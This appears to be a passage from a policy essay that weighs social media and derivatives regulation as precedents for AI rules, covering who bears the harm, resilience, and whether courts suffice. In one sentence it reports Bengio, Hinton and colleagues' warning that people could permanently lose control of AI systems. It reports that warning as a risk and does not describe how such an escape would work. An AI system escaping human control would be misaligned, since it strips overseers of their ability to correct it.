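People also disagree about who would bear the harm. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI that we made with social media* (2024), expect companies to exploit their users through advertising and surveillance, as social media platforms did. Gary Gensler worked on the 2000 act at the Treasury and later ran the CFTC as it wrote the Dodd-Frank rules. In 2023, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he warned that AI could cause a financial crisis if many firms relied on the same few models, a danger closer to the derivatives crisis. The derivatives comparison fits the AI safety rules before Congress better than the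 social media one, because those rules mostly concern severe harm to outsiders, although a chatbot's users can also be victims.

The two precedents are least helpful for judging whether harm from AI could be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. That worked tolerably well in both cases. But Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warn in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that people could permanently lose control of AI systems. Neither platforms nor derivatives posed that risk, so recovery from the harms they caused offers little reassurance to anyone who finds the warning plausible.

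At a 2023 hearing on AI, Senator Richard Blumenthal said "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". Thierer prefers to let courts and existing agencies deal with harms as they appear. The Meta settlement partly supports this approach, since it brought product changes and an auditor without a new federal law. But it came 22 years after Facebook started, when many of the children who had used its early versions were adults.
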